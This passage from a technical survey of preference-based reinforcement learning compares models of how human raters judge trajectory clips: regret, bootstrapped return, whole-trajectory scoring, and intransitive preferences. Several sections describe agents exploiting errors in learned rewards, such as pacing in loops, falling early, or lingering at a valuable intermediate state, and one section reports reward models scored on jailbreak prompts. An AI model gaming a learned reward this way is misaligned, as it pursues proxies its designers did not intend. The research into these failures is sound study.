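For the two clips on the grid, this gives a 98% chance that the rater prefers the steps towards the goal. The two views agree if both segments start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance, because the start values then cancel and no reward remains to be earned at the end. Researchers who simulate raters can avoid the conflict by comparing segments of this kind. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories by their sums of rewards, on the grounds that sums over short segments do not match human judgements. However, comparing full trajectories makes it harder to learn which steps mattered.

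### The lottery ticket

The definition can misjudge decisions whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs \$2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning \$1,000,000. It returns \$1 on average, so buying it is a mistake that loses an average of \$1. The formula above gives a losing ticket a regret of 2 and the winning ticket a regret of −999,998, so it rates buying the winning ticket as far better than the sensible decision not to buy.

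Knox and colleagues therefore remove the effect of luck. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return one can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the advantage of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Segment regret is the negated sum of the advantages:

$$\text{regret} = -\big(A^*(s_0,a_0) + A^*(s_1,a_1) + \dots + A^*(s_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big)$$

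Buying the ticket has an advantage of −1, so its regret is 1 whether or not the ticket wins. The two definitions agree on the grid, where nothing is random. Each step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, so the total regret is again 4.

It is unclear which definition describes people better. Someone may well prefer a clip of a winning ticket to one of a person walking past the kiosk. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they judge. For raters who judge outcomes, the first formula seems to fit better, because it includes luck but still counts the start and end states. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would determine the optimal policies, and report that regret predicted people's answers in a delivery game better than sums of reward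 did.

### What a rater has to know

The main objection to the regret model is that it requires raters to recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that raters with less expertise will be less able to do so. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) take the objection further in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, arguing that people build AI systems partly to help with decisions they cannot make well themselves.

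Their example is a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. One rater believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. This rater prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, and the learner has a correct model of it. If the learner assumes that the rater judges by regret and knows the grid's true layout, it can explain the preference only by a large reward at the left edge, even though the preference came from the rater's false belief about the grid.

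Marklund and Van Roy propose that people instead compare bootstrapped return, the rewards in the clip plus the value that they themselves expect from its final state:

$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1} + V(s_k)$$

Here $V$ stands for the rater's expectations, right or wrong. The learner fits two functions to the answers, a reward function for the rater's goals and a value function for the rater's beliefs. It then trains the policy on the reward function alone. In the treasure example, the rater's mistake ends up in the value function, so it doesn't affect the policy's training. A chess player who usually prefers clips that capture the queen may care only about winning, and a learner that separates this goal from the player's beliefs about how to achieve it can discover better ways to win.

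Their Alignment Theorem shows when this separation works. It assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures. It also assumes that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that the clip's effect on these imagined futures eventually fades. Under these assumptions, some pair of reward and value functions explains the person's choices, and the reward function in any such pair expresses the person's goals.

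They tested the idea with two simulated raters on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips, a large number for such a small grid, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same square, because the rater's expectations then cancel out.

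Bootstrapped return leaves out the value of the starting state, so it does not always agree with regret even when the rater's beliefs are correct. The grid shows the difference:

| Clip of two steps | Partial return | Segment regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal, starting 5 steps from it | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Away from the goal, starting 5 steps from it | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| Towards the goal, starting 20 steps from it | −2 | 0 | −20 |

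The agent in the last clip makes no mistakes, but its bootstrapped return is the lowest because it is still far from the goal. A coach who credits a good recovery from a bad position is judging by something closer to regret. Marklund and Van Roy note that their model could include a term for the starting state.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes instead that raters expect the agent to carry on with its current policy. Raters add up the discounted rewards in the clip, except for the last step, and then estimate how the agent will do from its last action onwards. Someone who watches a robot walk away from the goal would expect it to keep going, whereas the regret formula assumes that it turns round at once. The paper places its model between partial return, which needs no view of the future, and regret, which needs knowledge of the best possible behaviour. A rater can learn what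 this model requires by watching the agent.

Their algorithm, also called SP3O, trains a policy without a reward model. Several people judge each pair, and the share who prefer the first clip estimates the probability that a person prefers it. The inverse of the logistic function turns this probability into a difference in score. For example, 88% becomes a difference of 2. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better clip more probable, in proportion to the difference.

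The analysis also suggests how long a clip should be. Suppose the raters watch $N$ steps in total, in clips of $k$ steps, and their guesses about the future are wrong by at most $\nu$. Then, with probability $1 - \delta$, the error in estimating how good the policy is stays below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{k \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{k-1}\nu$$

The first term grows with clip length because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. The second is largest for short clips, where nearly everything depends on the rater's guess. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the viewing budget, as the formula predicts. On three simulated robots, SP3O did better over the longest runs than three other methods without reward models, when its clip length was well chosen.

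These tests provide little evidence about people, because the simulated raters followed the model's assumptions and their view of the future came from what the agent actually did next. The robot experiments also used 50 simulated answers for every pair. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs very many answers throughout training, which limits it to tasks where feedback is easy to get.

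### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems still assume that raters compare sums of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens if raters judge by regret instead. Both formulas apply the logistic function to the difference between the two trajectories' sums, which are sums of rewards in one formula and of advantages in the other. In either case, the learner fits a number to each state and action using the same loss. If raters judge by regret, that number is an estimate of the advantage, even if the system treats it as a reward. On the grid, the fitted "reward" would be 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both.

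Using an exact advantage function as the reward does not change the optimal policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest return an agent can get from any state is 0. It gets this return by always choosing the best action, as it would under the true reward. The discount factor makes no difference because all later rewards under this policy are 0.

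An agent that knows the advantages therefore doesn't need reinforcement learning. It can act greedily by picking the action with the highest advantage in each state. Reinforcement learning with the advantages as rewards also works, and may be faster than with the true reward, because the agent gets immediate feedback on how good each action is. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 small grid worlds, using advantages learned from simulated comparisons, and found that a standard algorithm learned faster from them than from the true reward. This may help explain why learned rewards have worked so well in practice, and in 2017 sometimes even better than the true ones.

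Errors in the estimate can cause problems, especially a constant error. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot rule one out, because they do not determine the zero point. Suppose the fitted function is too high by 1.5 everywhere, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent gains 1 point each time it steps away and back, and it can repeat this forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the run. Reinforcement learning would therefore teach it to pace back and forth. If the function is instead too low by 1, every step has a negative score and the agent benefits from finishing early. That works in the grid, but a walking robot whose run ends when it falls might learn to fall. Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step avoids both problems, because adding a constant does not change which action scores highest.

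Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned function in 1,080 training runs on small grids, and the results differed in only 75. They had predicted that the outcome would depend on whether the most rewarding loop, a path that returns to its starting state, had a positive or negative total reward. A positive total should keep the agent going forever, and a negative one should make it finish. The sign of the total correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of the 75 runs.

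A partial remedy is to treat the end of a run as a state where the agent stays forever with zero reward, and to include clips that continue into that state. Comparisons with these clips give the learner a zero point. In the experiments, this moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Giving every run the same length also avoids the problem, and Knox and colleagues suggest this may be partly why the practice is so common.

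The same argument applies to language-model training, which treats each answer as a single action and ignores the later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The code is the same under either interpretation, but the second holds only if raters can foresee how a conversation will develop.

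### When the fitted reward is a value

The consequences can be much worse if raters judge by bootstrapped return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a learner that assumes raters compare sums of rewards can then learn a state's value in place of its reward. If the comparisons are between single moves from the same state, and they connect all the states, the fitted reward is exactly the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

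They illustrate the danger with an example that has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where it earns nothing and its attempts to leave succeed only occasionally. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay indefinitely. From there it can move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the waiting state. Suppose the goal gives 20 points and an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds once in 15 tries on average. The best policy always moves on to the goal and earns about 1.1 points per step.

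The intermediate state is valuable because it leads to the goal. If the waiting state's value is 0, the intermediate state's is about 16.8 and the goal's about 18.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards earns 16.8 per step by staying in the intermediate state, but only about 2.1 per step by going round the circuit. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect when the goal's reward is large enough and the waiting state is hard enough to leave.

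They see the same pattern in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a 2018 agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Exact advantages do not create this trap, because they subtract the value of the agent's current state. Being near the goal earns no reward, and no action has a positive advantage. The damage therefore depends on whether raters reward being in a good position or making a good decision.

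### Fitting a policy without a reward model

Recovering the true reward from judgements of regret can take a lot of computation. To calculate the regret of a clip under a candidate reward function, the learner has to find the best possible behaviour under that function. Each update changes the reward function, so in principle the learner has to solve the whole task again each time.

Early methods used successor features to approximate the optimum. The learner keeps a set of policies and works out in advance how much of each feature, such as steps taken or coins collected, each policy will accumulate on average. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the learner can then find each policy's value under new weights by simple multiplication and use the best one as an approximation. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, call such methods brittle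 because they need the right features and researchers had tested them only in simple grid worlds.

Contrastive preference learning avoids the calculation. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the size of the bonus. In this version the optimal policy and the advantages determine each other:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

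where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the optimal policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret formula. Leaving out discounting, the probability that a rater prefers segment $A$ becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_A \log \pi(a \mid s) \,-\, \sum_B \log \pi(a \mid s)\right)}}$$

The policy is now the only unknown. The learner fits it to the comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss and needs no reward model, value function or reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy on the grid steps towards the goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 1. Two steps towards the goal are $(0.8/0.2)^2 = 16$ times as probable as two steps away, so the formula gives a 16 in 17 chance that a rater prefers the steps towards the goal. If raters prefer them more often than that, training raises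 the probability of stepping towards the goal above 0.8. The constant error that causes problems with learned rewards cannot occur here, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

With unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model, the method finds the optimal policy. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no segment, so Hejna and colleagues give the losing segment less weight in the formula. This favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way of training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, is the special case of this method in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state.

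Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the robot's state, it beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images instead, it performed about as well as a method that learns a reward first, but trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. A program generated the comparisons in these tests based on regret.

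Results with human comparisons were mixed. Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on four sets of recordings of simulated robots, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. It was clearly best on one set. On another it scored 48, while two methods based on reward models scored 72 and 77. They suspect that the comparisons in that set did not follow the regret model, because one person had made them all using rules fixed in advance. Because there were so few human comparisons, they also had to train a separate model to predict people's preferences and use it to label more pairs.

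More recent work questions whether decisions should be judged against optimal behaviour. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 criticism that contrastive preference learning can confuse chance in the environment with the behaviour of the policy that produced a clip. This distorts the fit when the clips come from many different policies. The paper's own method, RePO, compares the best achievable value with the value that the policy that wrote the text would go on to achieve. Like SP3O, it accounts for how the observed agent is likely to continue.

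Kim and colleagues apply this to unfinished reasoning. Someone who judges half a solution to a maths problem imagines how it will go on and what the writer could have done instead. Many automatic labels also measure what is likely to follow a step, because programs produce them by completing the solution several times from that step and counting the correct answers. However, common training methods treat such a label as a reward for the step itself. RePO improved results on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences.

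## The view that a trajectory is judged as a whole

Other researchers doubt that people add up rewards or advantages as they watch. A rater may care about the order of events, the worst moment, the ending, or whether the robot finished its task. Psychologists have found similar preferences in daily life. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites experiments in which people preferred a rising series of payments, even when it paid less in total. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, not by its average. *PREFAB* (2026) applies this rule to how people report their own emotions.

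An additive model cannot reproduce the preferences of a rater who judges a clip only by its worst moment. Suppose this rater compares two-step clips. The rater considers one stumble as bad as two, so the model must give a stumble the same reward as a good stride. But the rater also prefers a clip with no stumbles to a clip with one, so the model must give a stride a higher reward than a stumble, which contradicts the first requirement.

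### A key and a door

The order of events in a trajectory causes the same problem. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three squares. It picks up a key by stepping onto the left square, and a door on the right square opens if the robot arrives with the key. The robot's state records only which square it is on.

| Step | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle, go left | middle, go right |
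| 2 | left, go right | right, go left |
| 3 | middle, go right | middle, go left |
| 4 | right, go left | left, go right |

In clip A, the robot fetches the key and then opens the door. In clip B, it finds the door locked and picks up the key too late. Both clips contain the same four state-action pairs, so their total rewards are equal under every reward function. The standard formula therefore predicts that raters will split evenly, but a rater who wants the door open will choose A.

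Adding one bit to the state, to record whether the robot is holding the key, solves the problem. Standing at the door with the key and standing there without it are then different states. If the reward is 4 for the first and 0 for every other state, clip A's rewards sum to 4 and clip B's to 0, and the formula now predicts a 98% chance that the rater prefers A.

A similar repair works for any judgement of a whole trajectory. If the state contains everything that has happened so far, each step's reward can be the change it makes to the trajectory's score up to that point, and the rewards then add up to the score of the complete trajectory. For the rater who looks at the worst moment, the only history the state needs is the worst moment so far, and a step gets a negative reward when it sets a new low. Additivity is therefore as much an assumption about what the state contains as about how people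 judge. But a state that contains the whole past never occurs twice in a trajectory, so a learner can hardly generalise from it. The history kept in the state has to be small to be useful, and a person or an algorithm has to work out what to keep.

### Scores for whole trajectories

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use a general model that does not need a reward for each step. A function $\phi$ describes each trajectory $\tau$ by a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and the score is a weighted sum of these:

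$$s(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + w_2\phi_2(\tau) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(\tau)$$

The Bradley–Terry model turns these scores into predicted preferences. The learner knows the features and estimates the weights. A feature can be the length of the run, the lowest point the robot's body reached, or 1 if the door opened and 0 if it didn't. The standard model is the special case in which every feature of the trajectory is a sum over its steps, $\phi(\tau) = \sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)$.

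With such a score, the agent may have to remember its past to behave well. In the middle of the corridor, the robot should go left if it hasn't yet fetched the key and right if it has. A policy based only on the current square can't distinguish these two situations. It does best by choosing left or right with equal probability, which opens the door in a quarter of four-step runs, while a policy with memory opens it every time.

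But memory makes the search much larger. In the corridor, there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to assign one of two moves to each square, and $2^{777}$ ways to assign a move to every conceivable record of squares and moves over four steps. Pacchiano and colleagues nevertheless prove limits on how much their learner loses while it searches for the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) also scores whole trajectories and allows policies with memory, but its learner uses graded marks instead of comparisons.

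### Reward models that learn what to remember

In practice the right features are usually unknown. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let a neural network find them. Multiple instance learning is a branch of machine learning in which each label applies to a bag of items and the items have no labels of their own. Here the bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps. The model adds a hidden state $h$ that acts as the memory:

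$$\text{score} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

A recurrent network reads the steps in order and updates a few numbers after each. It learns the reward $r$ and the update rule $\delta$ from labels on whole trajectories.

One of the five test tasks resembles the corridor. An agent moves around a square area, and a treasure zone gives rewards only after the agent has visited a key zone. The state contains nothing but the agent's position. Early and colleagues compared an additive model with three recurrent ones and measured the mean squared error for whole runs and for single steps:

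| Model | Error for whole runs | Error for single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, no memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Scores the run from its final memory | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Gives each step a reward based on memory | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as a direct input | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The second model predicts the value of whole runs best, but its rewards for single steps are almost as inaccurate as the additive model's. These rewards are differences between its scores for successive parts of a run, and training did not require those scores to be accurate.

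The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and included the learned memory in their state. Agents using the last model in the table came closest to the performance of agents with the true reward and true memory, and outperformed them on two tasks. Agents with the true reward but no memory did poorly. These experiments show that a network can discover what to remember. They provide little evidence about people, because a program labelled each run with its exact return and the tasks were designed to be impossible for an additive model.

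### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, applied the idea to human comparisons and added a second one, that some moments count for more than others. They score a segment by a weighted sum

$$S = w_1 \hat r_1 + w_2 \hat r_2 + \dots + w_k \hat r_k$$

in place of the plain one. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$. The importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including what comes later, since a turn may prove decisive only once the robot has reached the goal.

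The network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its first layer reads the segment in order and summarizes the past at each step. A second layer turns each summary into a reward, and also compares every step with every other step to compute how much attention each gets. Averaging these shares of attention gives the weights, which add up to 1. The whole network is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

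Suppose clip A has rewards 1, 0 and 2 with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and clip B has rewards 0, 1 and 0 with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A's score is 1.7, of which 1.6 comes from its last step, and B's score is 0.6. The model therefore gives a 75% chance that the rater prefers A.

The agent trains only on the rewards $\hat r_t$, without the weights. It therefore maximises an ordinary sum, in which a moment that decided the rater's answer has no extra weight.

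Kim and colleagues compared pairs of three-second clips themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each dataset of recorded behaviour. They tested their model against an additive model and the best recurrent model from the earlier work. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, except for the robot arm, where the numbers are success rates.

| Tasks | Additive | Recurrent | Preference Transformer | True reward |
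|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| One- and two-legged robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Most of the gain in the second row comes from one of its four datasets, where the score rose from 11.6 to 84.5. A one-legged robot also learned to do two backflips in a single jump, using a Preference Transformer reward trained on 300 comparisons. A reward for this trick has to count the rotations, and an agent with an additive reward failed to learn it.

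The Preference Transformer's lead in the maze does not necessarily come from the way people judge. In a control experiment, a program answered the same kind of questions by adding up the true rewards, as the standard view assumes, and the Preference Transformer still scored 50.0 against the other model's 26.3. Kim and colleagues suspect that a reward that uses the past is easier to learn from. For the one- and two-legged robots, the two models scored nearly the same with the program's answers (80.1 and 79.6), and the gap appeared only with human answers. This fits the view that people judge the whole clip, although the evidence comes largely from that one dataset.

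### Later tests

Later comparisons have been less consistent. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected answers from about 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics. With the training algorithm Kim's team used, an additive model scored 73.3 on walking and running tasks and a similar transformer scored 69.1. The two were level in the mazes. With a different algorithm, the transformer scored 71.8 on the walking and running tasks and the additive model 51.9, so the choice of algorithm can decide which reward model looks better.

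Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used answers from the same collection and found a large advantage for models with memory. On walking and running, their additive model scored 60.7 and a newer transformer scored 77.4. Their own transformer, which also allows for raters with different standards, scored 84.3. The additive model won only one of 13 tasks, closing a window with a robot arm, where the movement varies little and raters hardly disagree. But on one large maze, their additive model scored 6.4, while the additive model in *Uni-RLHF* had scored 49.9 with the same training algorithm. That was also higher than the score of either transformer in *PrefMoE*. The gap between the two additive models suggests that results depend heavily on how carefully researchers set up the baseline.

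Reward models with memory also seem to need more data. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained the additive model and the Preference Transformer, which has memory, on eight robot-arm tasks. The Preference Transformer did worse than the additive model on seven tasks when trained with 100 comparisons, and on six with 200. The researchers think this is probably because it is more complex.

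*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) keeps the memory but drops the Bradley–Terry model. The system splits the pairs into a set of winners and a set of losers, and learns to summarise each set as a list of numbers that distinguishes it from the other. The agent's reward at each step is the similarity between its run so far and the summary of the winners. Performance stayed stable when up to 20% of the answers were wrong, whereas the performance of some rival methods fell by as much as 73% on individual datasets. One drawback is that a poor clip that beat a worse one still counts as a winner.

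When a task's stages must be completed in a known order, comparisons don't require a human. In *RLAF* (2025), a small automaton tracks progress through the stages and labels the better segment in each pair, and the agent learns from these labels.

### Finding the step that mattered

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps led to a preference, gets harder as runs get longer. A comparison of two 1,000-step runs provides at most one bit of information about 2,000 steps. If the reward model gives only a single score at the end, the agent must find out by trial and error which of its 1,000 actions raised that score.

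Splitting the score into rewards for each step does not guarantee useful guidance. Gao and colleagues plotted the rewards an additive model had learned for closing a box and found that they were almost the same at every step. The loss can be low even when the curve is this flat. If the preferred clip earns 0.04 more per step than the other clip, the difference over 100 steps is 4, and the model gives the preferred clip a 98% chance of being chosen. The Preference Transformer's curve varied more but was still far from the true reward.

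Using extra information to weight the steps can help. Gao's team gave more weight to the steps in each clip that most resembled a single expert demonstration. With 100 comparisons, success at closing the box rose from 1.6% to 46.8%, and the method beat the additive model on all eight tasks. However, the method requires someone who can demonstrate the task, which comparisons were meant to make unnecessary. Yu and colleagues describe a variant that takes the weights from a network trained to predict how the environment will change.

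*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) extracts many comparisons from a single run. A person watches a robot and steps in when it goes wrong. One version of the method assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each earlier moment counts as better than a later one. Another version, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes that the behaviour improved to a peak and then declined, so the algorithm has to locate the peak.

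For answers from language models, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) treats early tokens as more important than late ones, as its title suggests.

### The additive reply

Defenders of per-step rewards can accept the example of the key and keep their model. They can reply that the designer left the key out of the state, and that summing per-step rewards works once the key is included. The recurrent models support this reply because they also sum per-step rewards, over a state that the network has enlarged.

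A second remedy is to compare short clips, because one or two seconds leave little room for peaks, endings or a change of order. Short clips do not help when the state is incomplete. For example, if the state omits whether the robot is holding the key, a rater can still see the key when the robot is at the door, so the learner receives contradictory answers about steps that look identical to it.

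Per-step rewards are also easier to optimise. When Kim and colleagues gave their policies some information about the past, as the theory recommends, the average score in the mazes fell from 49 to 38. They suspect the drop was caused by the training algorithm's settings, which were chosen for policies without memory.

A designer can also inspect a per-step reward and correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a handwritten reward function and uses comparisons to train a network that corrects the reward for each transition between states. A penalty keeps the corrections small for pairs that the handwritten reward already ranks correctly. If it ranks a pair wrongly, the penalty discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's rewards, so the network mostly lowers those of the other trajectory. A few corrections may be enough, and the method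 needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps per-step rewards, but asks raters to explain their choices and trains the model to predict their reasons as well.

A reward model with memory may also learn biases in human judgement that the agent should not exploit. Early and colleagues imagine a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. If customers follow the peak-end rule, a planner that maximises their ratings will concentrate on one excellent day and a pleasant last evening. An additive model would give every day equal weight, but it would model the ratings inaccurately. Early and colleagues argue that the reward model should include the bias, but leave open whether the agent should maximise the ratings or the experience being rated.

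## The view that preferences need not come from one score

The views described so far all give each clip a single score, but they differ in how they assign it. A fourth view replaces the scores with the probability that a rater prefers one clip to another. Under this view, there may be no set of scores that reproduces these probabilities.

### What a single score implies

A single score makes preferences transitive. If raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, then A has the highest score and C the lowest, so raters must usually prefer A to C.

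Using one score also makes the predictions for different comparisons depend on each other. Suppose two clips of the walking robot are identical, except that in one it stumbles slightly at the end. The clean clip wins 52% of the time against a clip of a quite different gait, and the stumbling clip wins 50% of the time against that same clip. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the clean clip beats the stumbling one only 52% of the time. But nearly everyone would prefer the clean clip, because the stumble is the only difference between the two.

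Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 times for models from the same lab. Such votes can still be transitive, so the ranking may be right even though the predicted margins are wrong. But the error is largest between a new version of a model and the old one, a comparison developers care a lot about.

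Luce's axiom also implies that a new option takes votes from the existing ones in proportion to their strength. Bakshi and colleagues had language models choose among three answers, two of which were nearly the same. Across all prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but the effect was weaker within individual prompts.

A single score gives every rater the same ordering of trajectories. If one rater prefers a fast gait and another a steady one, a learner that fits one score to their pooled answers treats the disagreement as noise.

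### A cycle of three gaits

Suppose three raters compare three gaits: A is fast, B is steady and C is quiet. The first rater ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a learner asks a random rater for each comparison, each of these majority preferences has a two in three chance of being the answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example with the same structure to show that the combined preferences of consistent people can be inconsistent.

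One person's preferences can also form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who judges a robot by position, speed and stability, and picks whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. If these criteria rank the gaits as the three raters did, this person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time.

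If raters compare each pair of gaits equally often, the Bradley–Terry model that best fits their answers must match each gait's actual win rate, averaged over its opponents. Gait A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, for an average of 1/2, and B and C also average 1/2. Equal scores for all three gaits predict exactly these averages, and because the loss is convex, no other scores fit better.

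The fitted model therefore predicts a probability of 0.5 for every comparison. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model using the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. More answers would not narrow the gap, because no set of scores can reproduce the pattern.

### Winners without a score

Voting theory has several ways to pick a winner from pairwise results alone. A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options, however narrowly. A Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating another option. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options, chosen so that no option beats it more than half the time.

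These rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A's average chance of winning is 51%, but B's is about 70% because it beats C so often.

| Rule | The cycle | A wins narrowly, B beats C easily |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | none | A |
| Copeland winner | three-way tie | A |
| Borda winner | three-way tie | B |
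| von Neumann winner | each gait a third of the time | A every time |

In the cycle, gait A meets itself, B and C equally often when it plays against the lottery, so it wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of the time. Other lotteries do worse. For example, a lottery that shows A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each loses to C 54% of the time. A Condorcet winner may not exist, but a von Neumann winner always does, by the theorem on two-player games that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

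A cycle can involve only some of the options. If the robot can also crawl, and crawling loses to all three gaits, there is still no Condorcet winner, but crawling is worst. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it, and here it consists of the three gaits.

### When raters disagree

When raters disagree, the option most of them prefer can have the lower average gain, even with only two options. Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from option A and nothing from B, while 40% gain nothing from A and 10 from B. Raters prefer A in 60% of the comparisons, but the average gain is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from B.

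When people disagree, the standard fit favours the majority's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited answers on pairs chosen uniformly at random, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, which is each option's average chance of being preferred to another. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

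A better way of analysing the comparisons would not solve this. If the 40% in the example gained only 1 from B, the average gain from B would fall to 0.4 and A would become the better option, but the raters' answers would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average value when the raters' differences are hidden. A learner would need other information, such as how much each person cares.

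In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's gain from an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking. An enormous gain then counts no more than a small one if both put the option at the top. This can prevent a few people with extreme preferences from outweighing everyone else. The distortion disappears in the special case where differences between raters act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. The fit then ranks the options by average value.

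A voting rule can also give people a reason to lie. In the second example in the table, supporters of A could claim to prefer C to B. If 40% of all raters did this, B and C would each average 49.5%, and A would be the Borda winner with 51%. If 50% did, C would win instead.

Raters can also disagree because they followed different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset of chatbot answers in which raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

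The proposed remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is narrow when raters agree and wide when their criteria conflict. Judging answers by the low end of the range reduced the failures to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model trained on the same data. The method doesn't require a record of which instruction each rater had.

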